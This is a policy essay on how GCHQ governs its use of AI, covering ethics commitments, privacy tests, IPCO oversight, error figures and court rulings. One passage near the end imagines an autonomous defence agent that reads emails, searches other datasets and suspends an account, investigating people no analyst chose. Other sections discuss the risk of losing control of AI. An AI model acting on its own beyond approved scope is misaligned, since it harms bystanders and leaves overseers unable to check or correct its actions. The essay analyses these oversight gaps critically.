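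OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, while the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies know exactly what they found, so their earlier date is some evidence that 2030 is late. But their systems are newer and simpler than a health service's, and they can change them faster.

In May Keast-Butler also said that frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines in technologies our society relies on". That sentence describes the December discovery better than her passage on quantum computers, although nothing public suggests that she knew of the discovery in May. Her practical advice still applies, because the new standards protect against both dangers. The episode also tests her idea of sovereignty. Britain's cyber agency learned from the NSA, through classified channels, of a weakness in encryption that British citizens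 use. The alliance worked as she said it should, but American companies made the discovery and consulted the American government on what the public could know.

### Dangers from AI itself

Keast-Butler describes the misuse of AI more fully than any other danger. In 2024 she said that child sex offenders were using AI to create increasingly severe material and that fraudsters were using it to write convincing phishing emails. She said others were using it to improve ransomware, break into systems and spread disinformation. In 2025 she added that AI was making it easier for less skilled criminals to get started.

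The flaws that frontier AI exposes are a separate problem, because they can cause trouble even when the person who finds them means well. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the flaws they found to the government. But once one laboratory's model can find a flaw, another's probably can soon, and defenders have only until then to fix it.

She is vaguest about autonomy. In the lecture she spoke of "increasingly sophisticated agents, and greater system autonomy", then called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" that also carried risks. She said that as it became more autonomous, people had "an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good", but she did not describe anything an autonomous system might do wrong. She also gave no argument for calling AI "unstoppable". If it is, people can only use it well and protect it, and there is no point in discussing whether to slow it down.

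Keast-Butler does not discuss AI escaping human control in either speech or in the reported interview. Metreweli did discuss it at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. She used the phrase "potentially catastrophic risks" for misuse, such as rogue actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons or to attack the cryptography behind the world economy. She raised the danger of losing control separately. She called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, "imminent", and wanted mechanisms to keep AI from surging beyond people's "ability to oversee or control" it.

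The government's language changed in the six months between the two speeches. ABC News noted that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned in the same week as Metreweli's speech that AI might develop beyond human control, so she may have been expressing a new official position as much as a personal one. Keast-Butler also made a statement after the lecture, as NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026) lists a message from her in that year's annual review.

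Metreweli urged developers to keep humans involved in all key decisions, while Keast-Butler asked in 2025 where GCHQ could take humans out. Keast-Butler was talking about automation inside an agency, where many decisions are routine, so the two positions could be compatible, depending on which decisions count as key.

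## What does GCHQ mean by lawful and ethical AI, and who checks?

In the 2026 lecture that ThePrint published, Keast-Butler said GCHQ was putting frontier AI into its operations "responsibly and ethically", but she didn't explain what analysts or programmers must do to meet either standard. The agency's fullest public explanation is *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper it published in February 2021 under her predecessor, Jeremy Fleming.

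GCHQ took much of its approach from a 2019 guide by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. The guide treats most harm from AI as accidental, such as when designers leave a fault unresolved or people use a system for a job it was never meant to do. GCHQ added poor cyber security to these causes, since an attacker who tampers with a model can change its output.

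The idea of augmented intelligence came partly from the 2020 study by Babuta and colleagues. The study concluded that AI raised new questions about privacy and human rights, and that the agencies should deal with them under existing law, with better guidance. GCHQ had close ties to both of its main advisers, though that doesn't make their advice bad. It had helped to set up the Turing Institute and had paid for the 2020 study.

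### The commitments of 2021

GCHQ grouped the ethical problems under fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability, and privacy.

Unfairness often starts with the training data. The paper mentions speech and face recognition software that fails for large parts of society. Designers can also introduce bias when they choose which facts about a person to feed into a model, or when they give it an unacceptable goal, such as guessing a target's ethnicity from unsupported assumptions. GCHQ promised to examine its models' outputs for discrimination, but set no standard for how much bias would be too much.

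GCHQ used "empowerment" to mean that software should make people better able to make decisions. Under augmented intelligence, for example, a program might flag an odd bank transfer, but an analyst would find out who sent it and decide whether to tell the police.

Transparency is difficult because nobody can fully trace how some deep-learning models reach a conclusion. GCHQ's answer was to test whether a method works reliably and show its margins of error in a form non-technical staff can understand. It said a model's conclusion about a person should be only one part of the evidence. It also promised a plan for maintaining each system, because a model that could spot malicious software a few years ago will miss newer kinds.

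The paper's next steps included an AI Ethical Code of Practice, training for all staff, more varied recruitment and a way to refer novel or difficult uses of AI upwards for review. GCHQ gave no dates. It described the code as an internal policy with guidance for developers, so it could have finished the code years ago without publishing it. Keast-Butler did not mention the code in her lecture. GCHQ already had one safeguard, an Ethics Counsellor appointed in 2014. This senior civil servant advises staff and keeps the board informed.

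### The privacy test, applied twice

GCHQ's most precise commitment is about privacy. Before intruding on it, an analyst must show that the activity is necessary, meaning it serves one of the agency's legal purposes and there is "no reasonable prospect" of getting the information by other means. The activity must also be proportionate, so the analyst weighs the intrusion against the likely value in each case and chooses the least intrusive method that will work.

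GCHQ said it makes this assessment when it uses operational data to train or test a model, and again when it uses the model to analyse operational data. The people whose messages GCHQ uses to train a model may have no connection with the people it later uses the model to find.

Suppose GCHQ wants a model to find messages about smuggling people across the Channel, and the messages are in a dialect that ordinary translation software handles badly. GCHQ holds 40,000 intercepted messages in the dialect, most from people who have nothing to do with smuggling.

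Staff first ask whether they need real intercepts. The model could learn the dialect from public posts, but the smugglers' code words may appear only in private messages. If so, staff must decide how many messages to use, and someone has to read each one to label it. When this affects bystanders, IPCO's *Useful Definitions* calls it collateral intrusion, and IPCO expects authorities to assess it in advance and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

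Training a model on fewer messages can lead to more intrusion later. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 messages wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, while a model trained on 40,000 wrongly flags 0.1%. For every million innocent messages scanned, analysts would open about 9,000 fewer with the second model. After about 3.3 million, that reduction would offset the extra 30,000 messages that staff read during training. CETaS (2023), a research centre at the Turing Institute, recommended that agencies consider weighing intrusion during training against later reductions, and noted that they would need a way to measure those reductions. The people whose messages are read during training are also different from those who benefit later, and the later benefit is a forecast.

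Once the model works, GCHQ has to assess it again before using it. If investigators already have a smuggler's phone number, searching for that number may produce the same information with less intrusion, so using the model would not be necessary. If they have no such lead, they might use the model to scan one route for one month instead of a whole year's traffic.

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, is a set of questions for developers and inspectors. The questions cover the same trade-off between training and use, what harm false alarms would do, and whether people can keep up with the volume of results. The aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test.

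### The human rights objection

Soon after GCHQ published its paper, critics writing on about:intel, a website on intelligence and surveillance policy, welcomed the agency's openness but argued that ethics is not a governance framework. GCHQ had described fairness as something people recognise but would find hard to define. That makes it hard for a programmer to follow as a rule, and hard for someone treated unfairly to use in a complaint. Human rights law lists specific rights, has decades of rulings on when a state may interfere with them, and offers a remedy. The critics wanted GCHQ to use human rights law as the overall framework and fit ethics within it.

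They also objected to the necessity test. Human rights law requires a measure to be "necessary in a democratic society", whereas GCHQ's test for its analysts covers only whether the measure serves a legal purpose and whether other means are available. In the smuggling example, an analyst might want to scan the private messages of an entire immigrant community because a few members could be financing the boats. If there were no other way to find them, the search would pass GCHQ's test. A democratic society might still reject it, because it treats thousands of people as suspects and could make them afraid to speak freely.

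GCHQ's proportionality test could stop that search, since so much intrusion would need a very strong justification. The paper also mentions "a legitimate aim in a democratic society" when it explains interception warrants, so GCHQ had not forgotten the wider principle, although it left the phrase out of the analysts' test. GCHQ did not offer ethics as a replacement for law, and the Human Rights Act binds the agency whatever its own code says. The critics have a stronger case about fairness, because GCHQ promised it without setting a standard, which leaves an inspector little to check the promise against.

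### Authorisation and inspection

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs GCHQ's most intrusive powers, including bulk interception. Most warrants need a "double lock" of approval, first from a secretary of state and then from a Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the judges considered 27 bulk interception warrants in 2024 and refused none. Across all the powers, they refused 13 applications and asked for more information in 93 cases. The figures alone don't show whether the low refusal rate reflects careful applications or lenient judges.

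The Act has no separate warrant for an AI model. GCHQ carries out the two privacy assessments itself and makes them available for IPCO to audit. So although a judge approves bulk interception in advance, GCHQ can decide for itself whether a new way of analysing the intercepted data is proportionate, subject to later inspection.

IPCO (2025) set out its "scope of interest" in AI that March. It wanted to know how AI might increase the number of people that authorities can investigate, and how it might change the intrusion on them and on bystanders. According to the annual report, the scope covers tools that help to write warrant applications, carry out operations, analyse the results or manage the deletion of data. It also covers AI features in ordinary commercial software, so a "summarise" button in an office program could count if someone used it on intercepted material. IPCO was still gathering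 information, and the report's chapter on AI contains no findings about GCHQ.

IPCO is taking on this work with less money. Its 2025/26 budget was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. In October 2024 it cut the number of judges from 15 to 13 and each judge's commitment from 90 days a year to 80, reducing the total from 1,350 days to 1,040. IPCO said this would not affect authorisations, but warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

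Its Technology Advisory Panel helped to draft the AI position and joined an inspection of GCHQ in 2024. Computer Weekly describes the panel as six people, including academics and former spies. Former spies know how an agency works, but may share some of its assumptions. The experts in this field also work closely together. The panel's chair, Dame Muffy Calder, wrote the CETaS framework with Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald, who had both worked on the study GCHQ paid for.

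Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers, examines the agencies' policy, spending and administration. It can see secret evidence, but it normally looks at operations only after they have ended. People who think GCHQ has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, though most people spied on unlawfully would never find out.

### Bulk datasets and machine learning

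The 2024 amendments to the Act affect AI most directly through bulk personal datasets. These hold information about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. The amendments set lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge can approve a category of these datasets, and an agency can then add datasets that fit it without asking a judge each time.

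A lot depends on how the agencies define those categories. They showed IPCO some draft applications before the regime began, and IPCO raised concerns about the definitions. A draft government code also suggested that using data to build and test machine-learning models could help to show a low expectation of privacy. IPCO agreed that how data is used matters, but said that, depending on the model's purpose, this use "might actually suggest the contrary". For example, holiday photographs on a public website seem fairly harmless, but less so if someone uses them to train a face recognition system.

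IPCO's objection is consistent with GCHQ's promise to assess privacy during training as well as in use. The campaign group Privacy International went further in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, arguing that the draft codes had missed a chance to limit the ambiguity in the whole system.

The amendments also require a double-locked warrant when an agency examines a dataset that another organisation holds. This brings a judge into the decision, but the agency may not know exactly what the dataset contains. IPCO warned that auditing the searches could be technically impossible, or could leave a trail revealing who the agency was looking for.

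### Is everything GCHQ does legal?

Near the end of her lecture, Keast-Butler said, "Everything we do is legal, responsible and proportionate". If she meant this literally, it is inconsistent with the official error figures. GCHQ reported 116 errors to IPCO for 2024, up from 59 for 2023. Of the 116, 75 involved bulk interception or bulk equipment interference, which is hacking on a large scale.

IPCO attributed the rise in bulk errors to better reporting and more internal reviews, and found no sign of increased intrusion or of GCHQ keeping too much data. None of the agencies' errors suggested a systemic failure or an attempt to break the law. IPCO also classed none of them as serious, but the threshold is high. A serious error must cause significant harm or prejudice, and IPCO decided that a data mistake that sent police to the wrong address did not qualify. The tables sort errors by legal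 power, so they can't show whether AI caused any.

The law leaves gaps in the oversight of GCHQ's work. GCHQ receives intelligence from foreign partners that can include confidential conversations between lawyers and their clients. It must involve a judge when it intercepts such conversations under its own warrant. It does so voluntarily when they come from partners, and IPCO has asked the government to make this a legal duty. IPCO also found that an agency need not tell the data protection regulator about a serious personal data breach if the breach also counts as an error under the 2016 Act. IPCO would hear about the breach, but it has no power to enforce data protection law.

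Inspectors also need to see the right documents. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, certain assessments, the first such refusal by a public authority. The government released them in September 2024 after he challenged the decision.

Five months after the lecture, IPCO disclosed a bigger problem. GCHQ had lost track of USB sticks, hard drives and other portable media, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act, according to *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026). IPCO did not say that an adversary had any of them, and GCHQ treated it as a record-keeping problem. But the underlying issues had come up several years earlier, and GCHQ admitted that its tracking system had not been robust enough. An agency can't be sure it has deleted data, including data used to train a model, if it can't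 find all the copies.

The courts have found more fundamental faults. In May 2021, three months after GCHQ's ethics paper, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom* that Britain's earlier bulk interception regime had violated the right to privacy. Ministers had approved the warrants without independent authorisation. Warrant applications had not described the categories of selectors, which are search terms such as email addresses, and selectors linked to individuals had not needed prior approval. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

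The ruling did not ban bulk interception, and it concerned a law from 2000 that the 2016 Act has replaced. The double lock deals with the lack of independent authorisation. So the judgment doesn't show that GCHQ's present work is unlawful, but it does show the limits of official assurances. In 2013, when the old law was still in force and Edward Snowden had leaked details of GCHQ's surveillance, the agency also insisted that its work was lawful and proportionate.

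AI raises a problem the ruling did not settle. An official can read a list of selectors and reject one, but a trained model picks out messages by patterns it has learned, so there may be no list to approve.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Keast-Butler's. GCHQ works under detailed laws and reports most of its own mistakes, and IPCO has found a strong culture of compliance. But outsiders can't judge whether GCHQ's AI is proportionate, because they can't see what it intrudes on or what it finds.

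### Narrow tools and agents

In 2021 GCHQ wrote that AI could tackle only "very limited, tightly-defined problems, and then only with human support". It said computers with general intelligence would remain "the stuff of science fiction" for the foreseeable future at least, and gave the robot in the film *Ex Machina* as an example.

A single language model can now translate, summarise and write software, and an outside company has usually trained it. This weakens the part of the privacy test that covers training, because GCHQ can assess any operational data it adds, but the developer has already chosen the rest. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel suggests asking suppliers where their data came from, and whether they could receive leaked agency data if the agency trains a model further.

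Agents are a bigger challenge to augmented intelligence because they act on their own conclusions. The agentic defence Keast-Butler announced may fit the exception GCHQ made for firewalls in 2021, but an agent can do much more than a firewall. While investigating a break-in, it might read employees' emails to find how the attacker got in, look up the senders in another dataset and suspend someone's account. Each step could be reasonable, but the agent would have investigated someone no analyst had chosen to investigate.

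An analyst can't weigh necessity and proportionality separately for each of those steps if each takes seconds. GCHQ would have to approve types of action in advance, limit which data the agent could reach, and check its records afterwards. Approving types of action is similar to approving datasets by category, and a vague category would cause the same trouble. The panel's aid asks whether human judgement is involved when one AI tool triggers another or leads to more data collection. GCHQ's 2021 paper doesn't say what should replace the analyst's approval in such cases.

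Two reports in autumn 2026 questioned whether British law is ready for this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law on AI "patchy and confused", though it was discussing businesses and public bodies generally. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* objected that governments exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules they make. The full report behind it concluded that the 2016 Act leaves serious gaps on AI. Its account of how the agencies use AI is partly inference, signalled by words such as "likely", but readers can check its legal argument against the statutes.

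GCHQ wrote that its governance would "need to grow as the technology evolves". Its promises on testing and privacy could cover AI agents if they were worded more precisely, and GCHQ could sensibly start with its process for reviewing novel uses. It could keep its current augmented intelligence approach for decisions about suspects, but automated network defence needs a different rule that names who is responsible when an agent acts before anyone has reviewed the action.
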